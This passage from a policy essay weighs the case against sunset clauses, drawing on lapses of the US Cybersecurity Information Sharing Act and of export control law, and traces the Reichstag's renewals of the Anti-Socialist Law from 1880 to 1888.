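Critics also object to how the later votes work in practice. On paper, an expiry date obliges a law's supporters to find a majority to renew it, as the example of the 100-seat chamber showed. Donohue (2017), in *Transplantation*, argues that in counterterrorism the burden falls instead on those who want the law to lapse. After an attack, the executive asks for new powers and legislators tend to grant them, often in a hurry and without studying how the attack happened. The most onerous powers may carry an expiry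 date, but legislators who want to let them lapse have to show that the threat is over. That is close to impossible, since a quiet year can mean that the danger has passed or that the law is working. Donohue therefore compares the growth of counterterrorism law to a spiral rather than a pendulum that swings back.

German deputies refused a security law on 24 May 1878, and by 3 June they were reading that a socialist had shot the emperor. They could not have known that the gunman, Nobiling, was about to act, and the law would probably not have stopped him, since he had no ties to the party. Voters punished them for the refusal anyway. In later years, any deputy who considered letting the Anti-Socialist Law lapse had to reckon with the risk of being blamed for another such attack.

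An expiry date may even make this worse. Under a permanent law, a deputy who dislikes it can stay quiet, and nobody will blame him for the next attack. When the law is about to expire, he has to vote, and if he votes against renewal he can be blamed for whatever happens afterwards. This suggests that some of the indifferent members in the 100-seat chamber would vote to renew because that is safer. The argument is strongest for security laws, where one dramatic event can discredit a vote, and weaker where the harm from letting a law lapse would be slow or hard to trace.

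Berman gives two other reasons why the later votes disappoint. One is that supporters of sunset clauses misjudge how the world will have changed by the expiry date. In his speech, for example, Lasker counted on the Reichstag to amend the general law by 1881, so that nobody would need the special one. An expiry date does not make anyone amend the general law, and a government that prefers the special law has a reason not to.

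Berman's other reason is the president's dominance of counterterrorism policy. Bismarck, as chancellor, held a similar position in Imperial Germany. His officials applied the law, and he could respond to a refusal with an election. He could also use a renewal to ask for a stronger law, and he had accepted the short term partly in the hope of getting one later. The National Liberals' talk of a trial period leaves out this possibility, because it suggests that the law could only be kept or cut back.

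None of this proves that renewal has to be a formality, and observers draw different lessons from American surveillance votes. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that the expiry date on Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications, forces a real public debate in which the executive has to take part. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* puts more weight on what legislators know when they vote. Congress renewed Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act seven times before it reined in surveillance in 2015. It acted then only because the power was expiring and Edward Snowden had revealed how the National Security Agency was using it.

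## The case that an expiry date puts needed safeguards at risk

Berman and Donohue worry that legislatures renew bad laws, but other critics of expiry dates worry more that good laws will lapse. An expiry date is as much a threat to a rule that makes companies test a dangerous product as it is to a ban on a peaceful party.

Safety advocates who have won a safeguard on AI have reason to expect to have to bargain for it again at every renewal and give up part of it each time. Companies want to know what the law will be before they spend money complying with it. A specialist who could earn more at an AI company has little reason to join an agency whose powers may end in two years.

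In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for a general presumption against expiry dates, partly because they make it hard for governments and businesses to plan. She notes the argument that companies may do little to comply with a temporary environmental rule if doing so is expensive and renewal is unlikely. When legislators voted on renewal, they would then be judging a rule that had achieved little partly because it was temporary.

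### Winning by delay

Supporters of an expiring law need a majority to renew it, so opponents can win by delaying the vote until the law expires. Kysar cites the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who objected that sunset provisions merely shift the advantage of inertia to the opponents of regulation.

Legislatures often fail to act on a law for reasons that have little to do with it. A budget fight can take up the last weeks before the law expires, or a committee chairman can decline to schedule a vote. In one study that Kysar cites, temporary laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of committee chairs in Congress, even before Congress began to use such laws much more.

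A deadline also gives leverage to legislators who don't object to the law. They can refuse to help renew it until they get something else they want. Its supporters must then either grant the demand or lose the law, and they face the same choice at the next renewal.

The earlier calculation of what an expiry date is worth included only one renewal vote. Suppose that at each vote there is a 10% chance of losing a good law that a majority wanted to keep. Over nine years, the risk depends heavily on the length of the term:

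| Length of term | Votes within nine years | Chance that a good law survives them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 90% |
| 3 years | 2 | 81% |
| 2 years | 4 | 66% |
| 1 year | 8 | 43% |

These figures probably overstate the danger, because a law that has been renewed once is more likely to be renewed again, and a legislature can bring back a lapsed law. Still, the short terms that give legislators the most control over a bad law are also the most likely to let a good one lapse.

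Gersen's argument that expiry dates correct for public panic is also open to challenge because, as Kysar points out, people can underreact to a danger as well as overreact. They tolerate risks they already bear, dismiss evidence against what they believe, and mind an immediate cost more than a later one of equal size. She gives lead, asbestos and cigarettes as examples of harmful products that lawmakers took decades to regulate. If the public underrates a danger most of the time and takes it seriously only after an accident, it may be underrating the danger again by the time of a renewal vote three years later.

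### Lobbying at every renewal

Kysar's best evidence on lobbying comes from the "extenders", American tax breaks that Congress renews for a year or two at a time. Interest groups reward legislators with campaign contributions, votes and other benefits, which economists call rents. Frequent renewals let legislators collect these rents repeatedly, and limits on campaign contributions make a series of small payments more attractive than one large one.

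She quotes a lobbyist who explains that you tell the client you will fight for a permanent tax break but that even six months would be lucky. When Congress then grants a one-year extension, "your client thinks you're a hero and they sign on for another year". A staff member asked one member of Congress why the extenders were not permanent, and the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" President Obama proposed in his 2011 budget to make the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals. Senate Republicans wrote to him asking for the credit to be extended and improved instead.

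The tax scholar George Yin objects that legislators can extract the same favours by threatening to repeal a permanent law. Kysar answers that this threat is much weaker, because a repeal has to pass both houses, while a temporary law lapses if legislators do nothing.

Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's case against expiry dates compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. She wants a weaker presumption against expiry dates for emergency and experimental laws, and a first attempt at regulating AI could count as experimental.

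Tax breaks also differ from safeguards because the companies that benefit from them lobby to keep them, so Congress tends to renew them whether or not they work. The people a safety rule protects may not know it exists, and the companies organised to lobby are often the ones it restricts. Their lobbying would then lead Congress to renew the rule too late, or only in a weaker form.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

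The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. Companies that do so are protected from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure of what they share, provided they remove personal information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, adds that recent inspector general reviews have found no sharing of personal information in breach of the act. Congress gave the act a ten-year term.

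That term ended on 30 September 2025, just as a budget dispute shut down the federal government. The act lapsed on 1 October, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Congress did not extend it until 12 November, and then only to 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed a spending law that extended the act to 30 September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the law also backdated the protection to the first lapse. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December. On 8 December House leaders introduced another spending bill that would extend the act.

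Hardly anyone involved wanted the act to lapse. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to renew it until 2035, and that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November 2026, 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to renew it, and the draft Great American AI Act would also extend it. The case therefore fits the definition of an accidental lapse well.

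The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes how he blocked any long-term renewal without his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul would say that the expiry date has given him a rare way to check government overreach, but his complaint concerns officials' contacts with social media platforms, whereas the act mainly covers technical data about cyberattacks. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares its initials.

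The expiry date did not improve the act either. Several bills would have changed its substance, but the extensions of November 2025 and February 2026 changed only the date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* and an earlier post on the same site show. The act's definitions still do not mention AI. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, cites "no productive reform and repeated lapses" and recommends a permanent law that Congress would revise through ordinary hearings and amendments.

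How much damage the lapses did is less clear. CNAS says that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of a health-sector sharing group found companies less willing to send information to the government, and companies consulted lawyers more often before sharing anything. Computer Weekly judged that the first lapse had a limited effect on data-sharing. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. A short extension may not help much, because a company that has stopped sharing knows that the law will soon expire again.

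### Export controls without an export law

The United States restricts exports of civilian goods that also have military uses, such as machine tools and encryption software. For most of the period since the Second World War, these controls depended on laws with expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes what happened when Congress failed to renew them. When the law lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress passed a new Export Administration Act in 1979, but it also lapsed several times. Each time, the president turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows a president who has declared a national emergency to control foreign economic transactions.

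In 1990 President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency and cited the expiry of the Export Administration Act as the "unusual and extraordinary threat", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Emergency powers supported the export control system from August 1994 until 2018, apart from a ten-month revival of the old act in 2000 and 2001. Presidents kept the emergency going with annual notices.

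Congress tried to pass a replacement. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) called the emergency law "a poor instrument for maintaining export controls indefinitely", and in September 2001 the Senate passed the committee's bill by 85 votes to 14. In the House, one committee added 35 amendments, another changed the bill again, and the bill went no further. Senator Michael Enzi had already counted 12 attempts at change since 1994, according to the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*. Members who wanted more exports and members who wanted tighter security could not agree on a text. The emergency powers may have made agreement less urgent, because the controls continued whether or not Congress passed anything.

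The lapse therefore left the restrictions in place under a different legal basis. The Export Administration Act had required the president to renew foreign policy controls every year and report their aims to Congress. After it expired, a president could still follow these rules but no longer had to. The expiry date had also made supporters of export controls find a majority to keep them, but after the lapse Congress could no longer end the controls by doing nothing. Since 1985 it has been able to end a declared emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of the controls would probably have needed two thirds of each house.

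In other ways the emergency law was weaker. The expired act had largely kept the courts from reviewing export decisions, and a president could not extend that exclusion by emergency order. Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals. Penalties were lower until 2007, when Congress raised them above those in the expired act, which suggests that it had come to accept the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) reports that some scholars see this kind of power as almost unchecked executive authority, while others argue that presidents often use it to carry out what Congress wants.

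The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, finally replaced the 1979 act and was in force when the Commerce Department used export controls against an AI company in June 2026. CNAS sees a similar risk with the information-sharing act and other security laws that depend on companies' cooperation. If these laws lapse, it argues, the government may keep making demands of companies by executive authority, and the companies would have a much less clear legal basis for complying.

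People who want an AI restriction to lapse should find out which other powers the government could use instead. If an emergency law would allow the same restriction, letting the statute expire may remove the statute's limits and reporting duties but leave the restriction in force.

### Whether a popular safeguard would survive

Supporters of expiry dates can reply that if most legislators still want a safeguard after watching it work for three years, they can renew it. If most don't, its advocates are asking for it to stay in force against the wishes of the legislature.

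This is a good argument in principle, but the American cases show two ways it can fail. Paul blocked a vote on long-term renewal of the information-sharing act, though the renewal would very likely have passed. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted some export control law, but no single text could get through both houses. The Reichstag was less exposed to the first problem, because the German government always brought its renewal bill months before the Anti-Socialist Law expired.

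The outcomes were better than the procedure. The information-sharing act came back within six weeks the first time and within days the second, with its text unchanged, and export controls continued throughout. These two laws are also well known because they lapsed, so they are weak evidence of how often good laws lapse. The 10% in the table is only an illustration.

An AI safeguard might be harder to renew than either the information-sharing act or export controls. Industry groups lobbied for the information-sharing act, but many AI companies would probably lobby against a rule that made them report dangerous incidents. The fallback matters too, as *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues. With export controls, key legislators could accept the emergency powers as a fallback. If an AI safeguard lapsed, there might be no rule at all, and a committee chairman who preferred that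 could get it by waiting.

A year without disasters could also count against an AI rule. Even if the rule had prevented accidents, companies could cite that year as evidence that they had never needed it. By contrast, such a year does little to help opponents of a security law.

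## How the renewals of 1880 and 1884 were won

The National Liberals had called the Anti-Socialist Law's first term a trial period, but Bismarck asked the Reichstag to renew the law in February 1880, more than a year before it was due to expire. He probably wanted to keep the question out of the election due in 1881, and he could still count on the majority that had passed the law in 1878.

### The five-year bill of 1880

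The government's 1880 bill would extend the law by five years, until March 1886, and change nothing else. In its written reasons, the government recalled that the deputies had added the time limit against the Bundesrat's wishes, to see how the measures worked. It then argued that open agitation had stopped but the socialists had rebuilt their organisation in secret, and that a law that would soon expire encouraged them to hold out. A government can make this argument about almost any temporary ban, and it may well be true, as Kysar's example of temporary environmental rules suggests.

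The written reasons also amounted to an admission that the government wanted to destroy the Social Democrats as a party. In 1878 its spokesmen had said that police measures could not wipe out ideas, but now the government argued for renewal simply because the party had survived. Deputies could have seen from the bill itself that the government was applying the law more widely than it had promised.

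### Lasker changes his mind

At the first reading, on 6 March 1880, Lasker said he was speaking only for himself. In 1878 he had hoped that the safeguards he helped to write would prevent abuse, but he now said that the police did as they liked with them. He said the police had pursued every socialist tendency and every known socialist, including people who had not broken the law, and that the government had imposed the minor state of siege and expelled people without good cause. He also thought the law had achieved its purpose, because the party's open propaganda and organisation were gone, so Germany could return to the ordinary law.

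Heinrich Marquardsen, speaking for the National Liberals, quickly said that the party disagreed. It considered the law useful and would renew it, though not for five years. Lasker left the party nine days later.

The trial-period argument depends on deputies like Lasker, who changed his vote because of the law's record. But he had been drifting from his party for some time, and few colleagues followed him. Most of his allies on its left wing, who broke away in August 1880 to form the Liberal Union, still supported renewal that year.

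Some Catholic deputies became more willing to support the law after its first two years. The Centre's right wing had opposed it in 1878 mainly because it feared that the government would use it against Catholics next. That had not happened, so Georg von Hertling and others saw little reason to keep opposing it. Count Ballestrem added that a deputy could renew an existing special law without approving of such laws in general. These deputies also wanted to please Bismarck, who was dismantling his measures against the Church. Their change of mind shows that reviewing a law can make legislators more comfortable with it when it mainly hurts other people.

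### What the Social Democrats told the house

The Social Democrats did not expect to stop the renewal, but they proposed deleting the law's most important sections one by one so that each would get its own debate. Bebel said openly that they did not want the proceedings shortened, because the Reichstag was the only place where they could air their complaints in public. After a sharp argument over procedure, the majority grouped the proposals together.

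The speakers still put complaints about the police on record. Bebel said that the police had forbidden every election meeting so far, although speakers in 1878 had promised that the ban would not apply to such meetings. Leopold Sonnemann, of the small democratic People's Party, complained that his party had been treated similarly. Bebel's "every" was probably an exaggeration, and the Social Democrats tended to generalise from single cases. Yet liberal newspapers also denounced the police's methods, and the National Liberals admitted individual excesses while playing them down.

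The Reichstag would have heard about some of this without a renewal vote. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Sozialdemokratie*, an entry in the index to the Reichstag's records, lists debates in March 1879 and on the day of the first reading in 1880 about the government's reports on the minor state of siege. But the renewal also let the opposition attack the bans on meetings and newspapers, and a complaints commission that Bebel accused of approving every police abuse.

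The majority, made up of the National Liberals and the two conservative parties, paid little attention. Its deputies sat through much of the second reading in silence and did not speak in the third. Newspapers reported the debates briefly because everyone already knew the arguments. So the vote of 1880 exposed overreach, and the deputies who decided it must have known about the complaints.

### What changed in 1880

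In committee, the Centre deputy Peter Reichensperger proposed to:

- confine the minor state of siege to Berlin
- end expulsions
- replace the complaints commission with a court
- make the police give fuller reasons for banning newspapers
- permit election meetings
- permit collections for the families of expelled men

The committee rejected all of this, with only four members in favour. It then cut the renewal from five years to three and a half, ending on 30 September 1884, and added that section 28 did not apply to Reichstag deputies during a session.

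Even this one concession only wrote into law what the Reichstag had already resolved. The police had expelled the Social Democratic deputies Fritzsche and Hasselmann from Berlin, and both came back to take their seats. The Spectator reported in February 1879 that the government had asked for leave to prosecute them. The Reichstag refused almost unanimously, and resolved that the law was never meant to keep a member from his seat. Accordingly, the bill's title, as given in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's entry on its rapporteur, *Marquardsen*, calls it an "authentic explanation" of the 1878 law. The deputies had protected themselves but nobody outside the chamber.

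The Reichstag did more for the families of expelled men, though only through a resolution. The Berlin police had issued an order against collections in November 1878, and several people petitioned against it. The committee had just refused to amend the law to permit such collections, but it now proposed a resolution stating that section 16 had never forbidden them, so long as the money went only to people whose breadwinner had been removed under the law. The Reichstag agreed on 19 April. In this renewal it did catch officials going beyond the text of the law, but the resolution only referred the petition to the chancellor for his consideration. In March 1881 Ignaz Auer and other Social Democrats brought the Bundesrat's reply before the Reichstag, which discussed it for two days together with the latest states of siege.

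The Reichstag passed the renewal on 4 May by 191 votes to 94. Fourteen Centre deputies voted for it, but it would have passed easily without them. The result had been clear from the start, because the parties that had made the law still wanted it and still had their majority. The conservatives said they had accepted the shorter term only because the committee had firmly promised them another renewal when it ran out. If so, some deputies had promised the result of the next review four years early, before they knew what the police would do in the meantime.

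### A majority against the law, on paper

The government lost its majority in the election of October 1881. The National Liberals and the two conservative parties won only about 124 of the 397 seats, while the Progressives and the Liberal Union together won 106 and the Centre 100. Most of the Centre and all the Progressives had voted against the law in 1880.

In January 1883 the Social Democrats asked this new house to repeal all special laws, including those against the Jesuits and the emergency powers in Alsace-Lorraine, hoping to win over the Centre and the Alsatians. Speakers for the Centre and the Progressives agreed that the Anti-Socialist Law had embittered the workers, but said they could not accept a motion that mixed such different laws. The house moved on to other business. Without a deadline, opponents of the law could criticise it without voting to end it.

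In a letter to Auer in January 1882, Bebel predicted that a majority for renewal would turn up in 1884. He thought all the parties were secretly glad of the law because they feared how fast the Social Democrats would grow without it. He expected the opposition to be silently grateful to whoever supplied the votes.

Meanwhile the authorities had partly eased off. From late 1881 they let legal newspapers and trade associations appear again and interfered less with local elections, because Bismarck was introducing social insurance and hoped to win the workers over. No Reichstag vote had required the change. But the authorities also used many more informers and continued the bans and expulsions.

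### Why Bismarck asked for only two years

The renewal bill of March 1884 would have extended the law by two years, again with no other change. Several of Bismarck's ministers had wanted three or more, and one had wanted to make it permanent. Bismarck insisted on two because he expected the Reichstag to refuse, and a refusal would look worse if he had asked for little. He could then dissolve the Reichstag and fight an election on the socialist danger, invoking the old emperor's name, as he had in 1878.

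Bismarck's target was the German Free-minded Party, which the Progressives and the Liberal Union had formed on 5 March 1884, the day the Bundesrat approved the bill. The new party had no settled organisation and was not ready for a campaign. Its members remembered that the National Liberals had lost 30 seats in 1878 after refusing the first bill.

Bismarck was ready to dissolve the Reichstag, but how much he hoped to lose the vote is less certain. On 10 May, the day of the decisive vote, he wrote to the emperor explaining the formalities of dissolution and asking him to postpone a journey to Wiesbaden in case they were needed. He could have written that letter even if he wanted the law to pass and was only preparing for defeat. His refusal of every compromise is better evidence that he wanted the Reichstag to reject the law, and the opposition was convinced that he did.

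The government gave thin written reasons for renewal. It claimed that the law had pushed open propaganda "somewhat" from the surface, but admitted that the movement was as strong as before. Even National Liberals noticed that this hardly showed the law was working. *Die Verlängerung des Sozialistengesetzes*, an article in a pro-government magazine, defended the law by comparing socialism to a disease that had grown for two decades, which no reasonable person could have expected to cure in six years. By that reasoning, neither success nor failure could count against the law.

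In March Emperor Wilhelm told the Reichstag's presiding officers that he would regard a rejection as directed against himself. The satirical magazine *Kladderadatsch* drew Bismarck offering the committee two eggs, marked "Dissolution" and "Anti-Socialist Law". In the caption, given in German History in Documents and Images' *For the Committee Debating the Anti-Socialist Law*, he tells the gentlemen that the selection is small this time and that they must choose one.

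### Chess in the committee

The bill went to a committee of 21, in which the Free-minded Party and the Centre together had 13 members. Ludwig Windthorst, who led the Centre, needed time because his party was divided over the law, so he got the committee to adjourn for nearly four weeks. He then proposed amendments to nine sections, covering meetings, the press, the complaints commission and the minor state of siege, as a first step back to the ordinary law.

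He also proposed a resolution calling for a law against the criminal use of explosives, and the committee adopted it unanimously. The government was blaming both Social Democrats and anarchists for several bomb attacks in 1883 and 1884. By supporting a separate law on explosives, the opposition could show voters that it took the attacks seriously without treating a parliamentary party as a terrorist group.

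*Ludwig Bamberger on the Extension of the Anti-Socialist Law* contains the diary account of Bamberger, a Free-minded member of the committee. He wrote that Bismarck proposed the renewal with pathos but wanted it to fail, and said of his own side: "We reject it with pathos but would really like to have it accepted". The Free-minded members voted for most of Windthorst's amendments, then voted against the amended bill. In public they said that they could not support even an improved special law. Bamberger explains that in private they wanted to leave the Centre facing the unmodified bill, and counted on the Centre to let it through.

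Both parties were trying to have the law renewed at the other's expense, and neither knew how the other would vote in the full house. At the committee's final vote, one party sent one of its own members out of the room so that it would be in the minority. The bill would then have passed by one vote, but Windthorst ordered August Reichensperger, Peter's brother, to lower a hand he had already raised. The committee tied at ten votes each, which meant the bill was rejected.

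### Richter's list

Eugen Richter, the former Progressive leader, was the loudest opponent of renewal in the new party. He had threatened to end the merger if the former members of the Liberal Union voted for it. Then he toured the country, found the mood unfavorable and changed his tactics, but he continued to speak against renewal.

On 5 May Richter met a few colleagues and, according to Bamberger, took out a sheet of paper on which he had calculated that the party would have to supply 25 votes. He said it would be much better if deputies who wanted to abstain voted in favour. He then had supporters of the bill summoned to Berlin and several opponents told to stay at home. One opponent, Louis Schwarz from Württemberg, was already in the building when Richter had him sent away. Bamberger called it "buffoonery without parallel".

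Bamberger disliked Richter, who always denied sending anyone away. But a newspaper close to the government described the manoeuvre in detail within days, and the vote count is consistent with its account. On 10 May the Reichstag renewed the law by 189 votes to 157. Twenty-six Free-minded deputies voted for it, one more than Richter had asked for, and 13 were absent. All but two of the 26 came from the old Liberal Union. The Centre, whose leaders had also made sure that the bill would not fail, supplied 39 votes in favour.

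The table shows how much the government needed each group, if everyone else had voted as they did.

| What might have happened | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 189 | 157 | passes |
| The 26 Free-minded supporters stay away | 163 | 157 | passes |
| The 26 Free-minded supporters vote no | 163 | 183 | fails |
| The 39 Centre supporters stay away | 150 | 157 | fails |
| The 39 Centre supporters vote no | 150 | 196 | fails |

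The house had renewed the law despite a nominal majority against it, because enough opponents feared an election more than renewal. Two days later, at the third reading, Richter solemnly condemned the colleagues whose votes he had counted and promised that it would not happen again. Bebel told the house what had really gone on and announced that no Social Democrat would vote for a liberal in the coming run-off elections. Despite its retreat, the Free-minded Party won only 67 seats that October, down from the 106 its two predecessors had won in 1881.

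### What the vote of 1884 exposed, and what it left alone

The debate of 1884 brought out abuses that the Reichstag had heard less about in 1880. Bebel described informers who tried to lure party members into offences. Robert von Puttkamer, the Prussian interior minister, defended the secret police even where it had broken the law, saying it was dealing with "criminals". He also cited Bebel's book on the past, present and future of women as proof of how dangerous the party was. The opposition objected that the deputies of 1878 had not meant to suppress theoretical writing, and the National Liberals' main newspaper agreed. Puttkamer, the minister responsible, made these admissions in public because he had to defend a renewal.

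In 1884 Stauffenberg, Lasker's old ally, told the house why part of the former Liberal Union had turned against the law since 1878. He blamed the lower authorities' illegal and arbitrary use of it. Lasker, who had died that January, had made the same complaint in 1880. So by 1884 several deputies, rather than one, had apparently learned from experience. This is probably the best evidence from either vote that the trial period changed anyone's judgment.

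It had much less effect on their votes. The historian Theodor Mommsen, who sat for the Liberal Union and then the Free-minded Party, wrote to his voters in Coburg that the law was reprehensible and harmful. He would nevertheless vote to renew it, because the government refused to soften it and people would blame the Reichstag for any unrest that followed a rejection.

The Social Democrats had largely given up on the debates. Bebel said at the first reading that speeches were useless because the parties decided everything behind closed doors. His party knew the most about the police's conduct, but it then took no part in the second reading, when the house discussed the sections one by one and could still have changed the text.

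The Reichstag renewed the law without changing its text. The new term was shorter than the last, but only because Bismarck had chosen it for his own purposes. Windthorst withdrew a resolution asking the Bundesrat to prepare a return to the ordinary law. As in committee, the Centre and the Free-minded Party together carried his amendments in the full house, and then the Free-minded Party voted down the amended bill.

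The plan to amend the law was perhaps the best chance in these years to narrow it. Puttkamer had said that the government would not accept an amended version, but without a renewal the existing law would have expired in September, so Bismarck would have had to choose between a milder law and none. He could still have dissolved the Reichstag, but he would have found it harder to tell voters that a house which had just passed an anti-socialist law was leaving them unprotected. Windthorst seems to have understood this. But the plan needed the Free-minded Party to vote for a law it rejected on principle, and its leaders preferred to let the harsher law pass with as few of their own votes as possible.

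## How the renewals of 1886 and 1888 were won

The extension of 1884 ran until September 1886. The election of October 1884 raised the government's supporters, the Conservatives, Free Conservatives and National Liberals, from about 124 seats to about 157, still some 40 short of a majority in the full house of 397. The Free-minded Party, which had embarrassed itself in 1884, now meant to vote against renewal as a bloc, so the outcome depended on the 99 deputies of the Centre.

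### Five years asked, two granted

The government asked to extend the law by five years, to 30 September 1891, as Die Grenzboten reported at the time in *Die Verlängerung der Giltigkeitsdauer des Sozialistengesetzes*. Richter's newspaper guessed that the government had asked for five years in order to get two.

In its written reasons, the government said that the socialist movement had spread since 1884 but that the law had made it less revolutionary. The original case for the law had rested on the danger of violent overthrow, so the government was conceding that this danger had shrunk while treating that as a reason to renew the law.

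Speakers from all sides of the debate also agreed that expelled men were carrying socialist ideas into towns and villages that the party had never reached. Puttkamer, the Prussian interior minister, accepted this but said he would rather put up with it than give up section 28.

Some of the law's own supporters now had doubts. Gneist, who had tried to rescue a mild version of the first bill in May 1878, had called in 1885 for the law to be softened. Six days before the debate, Johannes Miquel, the National Liberals' new leader, wrote to Marquardsen that the power to expel, one of the law's harshest, was unnecessary and harmful, and that the party should ask for its repeal. The party did not do so. In the Reichstag, Marquardsen asked only for a two-year term, so that the deputies could keep control over how officials applied the law, an argument his party had also used in 1878.

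### Why Windthorst's amendments failed again

Windthorst, the Centre's leader, reintroduced his amendments of 1884. He cared most about confining the minor state of siege to Berlin, which would have ended it in Hamburg and Leipzig. He opposed the law, but he also had to accommodate the Centre's aristocratic wing, which somewhat favoured it. Those deputies could defend a vote for renewal more easily at home if they had first tried to soften the law.

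Riots in Belgium then helped the government. They began in Liège on 18 March 1886 at a commemoration of the Paris Commune and spread to Charleroi, where new machines had cost many glass and iron workers their jobs. The fighting ended on 30 March, the day the Reichstag began its second reading. Puttkamer told the deputies that the riots were what happened when Social Democracy had a free hand. Bebel denied any connection, but added that if Germany were governed like Russia he would be a nihilist too. Puttkamer and Bismarck treated the remark as a confession of anarchism.

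The riots probably only widened the majority for renewal, because Windthorst had already signalled in February that the Centre would let a two-year renewal through. The National Liberals, however, thought the riots explained the clear majority. The riots did give the government a fresh cause for alarm just before the vote, so the deputies did not have the calmer debate that supporters of expiry dates hope for.

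On 31 March the house passed all of Windthorst's amendments, while the Social Democrats abstained. It then rejected the amended bill. The Free-minded Party voted against it because it was still a special law, and the government's allies because it was too weak. The house also rejected the government's five-year bill. It then accepted a motion from Hertling, of the Centre's right wing, to extend the old law unchanged for two years if everything else failed.

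A majority had preferred each softened section to the old one, yet the old ones stayed in force. Hertling's motion probably did the most damage, because it let deputies who wanted to keep the law safely vote against the milder version. If the last choice had been between the milder law and no law, the government's allies would have had to decide which they disliked more. The Free-minded Party and the Social Democrats also share the blame, because they could have supplied the votes for the amended bill. The Centre's newspaper *Germania* accused both of wasting the chance for the sake of doctrine.

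The Reichstag passed the two-year renewal on 2 April 1886 by 169 votes to 137. Of the Centre's deputies, 27 voted for it and 47 against. If those 27 had voted no, the renewal would have failed by 142 to 164. If they had stayed away, it would still have passed by five votes, because 14 Free-minded deputies were also absent. If those 14 had then attended and voted no, it would have failed by 142 to 151, so the opposition could have ended the law in 1886 without persuading any of the law's committed supporters.

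### Harsher enforcement after the vote

Nine days after the final vote, Puttkamer sent officials a decree on strikes. According to the trade-union history page *„Streikerlass“ vom 11. April 1886*, he told them that some conduct lay between crime and the lawful right to organise, and that the police had every reason to act against it if employers asked for help. The milder enforcement that had begun in 1881 ended in 1886. The police dissolved trade unions by declaring them political, expulsions rose again, and the authorities extended the minor state of siege to Frankfurt, Stettin and other places.

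The better explanation for this is that Bismarck had less reason to be lenient, because by about 1885 he could see that social insurance had not won the workers over. It also fits the worry that officials hold back before a vote and make up for it afterwards. Whatever his motive, the law the deputies had renewed in April allowed much harsher treatment than they had seen in the preceding years.

The reports required by section 28 could lapse before the Reichstag discussed them. The government imposed the minor state of siege on Frankfurt in December 1886 and dissolved the Reichstag in January 1887, before the deputies had discussed the Frankfurt report. According to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index, the Social Democrat Paul Singer and others asked the new house in April 1887 to have the lapsed reports on Frankfurt, Berlin, Altona and Hamburg submitted again. The house refused.

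### The bill to take away citizenship

The government had dissolved the Reichstag in a dispute over the army budget, and it campaigned on fear of France. The two conservative parties and the National Liberals formed an electoral alliance, the *Kartell*, and won 220 of the 397 seats. The Free-minded Party fell from 67 seats to 32. The Social Democrats' vote rose from about 550,000 to 763,000 while their seats fell from 24 to 11, according to their election pamphlet in German History in Documents and Images, *Die Sozialdemokratie und der deutsche Reichstag (1892)*.

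Bismarck now had a majority for renewal without the Centre, so he asked for much more. The bill would have extended the law to 30 September 1893 and raised some of its penalties. It also contained two new powers:

- A new section 22a would have extended the power to bar professional agitators from particular towns to cover anyone convicted of belonging to an association that tried to hinder the enforcement of the law.
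- The authorities could have taken away the German citizenship of these people, and of anyone punished for distributing banned publications, and expelled them from the empire. The same would have applied to people who attended socialist congresses abroad.

The bill's main target was the *Sozialdemokrat*, the party newspaper that supporters smuggled in from Switzerland. Anyone convicted of distributing it could have lost his citizenship. The government also meant the bill to answer the complaint that expelled men spread socialism in the countryside. It could have done so by narrowing the expulsion power, but it proposed to send the men abroad instead. Bismarck quoted a coastal proverb that whoever will not help to build the dike must leave.

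Ludwig Bamberger, a Free-minded deputy, suspected that the bill's real purpose was to keep Social Democrats out of the Reichstag. They had to hold their party congresses abroad, and a man without citizenship could not sit in the house. If Bamberger was right, the bill would have removed the people who told the deputies at each renewal what the police were doing.

Otto von Helldorff, the Conservative leader, thought the measure mild compared with the outlawry of earlier times, since the people it affected could still go anywhere else in the world. In its written reasons, the government was less confident about the law than usual and admitted that the Social Democrats had become neither smaller nor weaker in nine years.

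### The evidence about police agents

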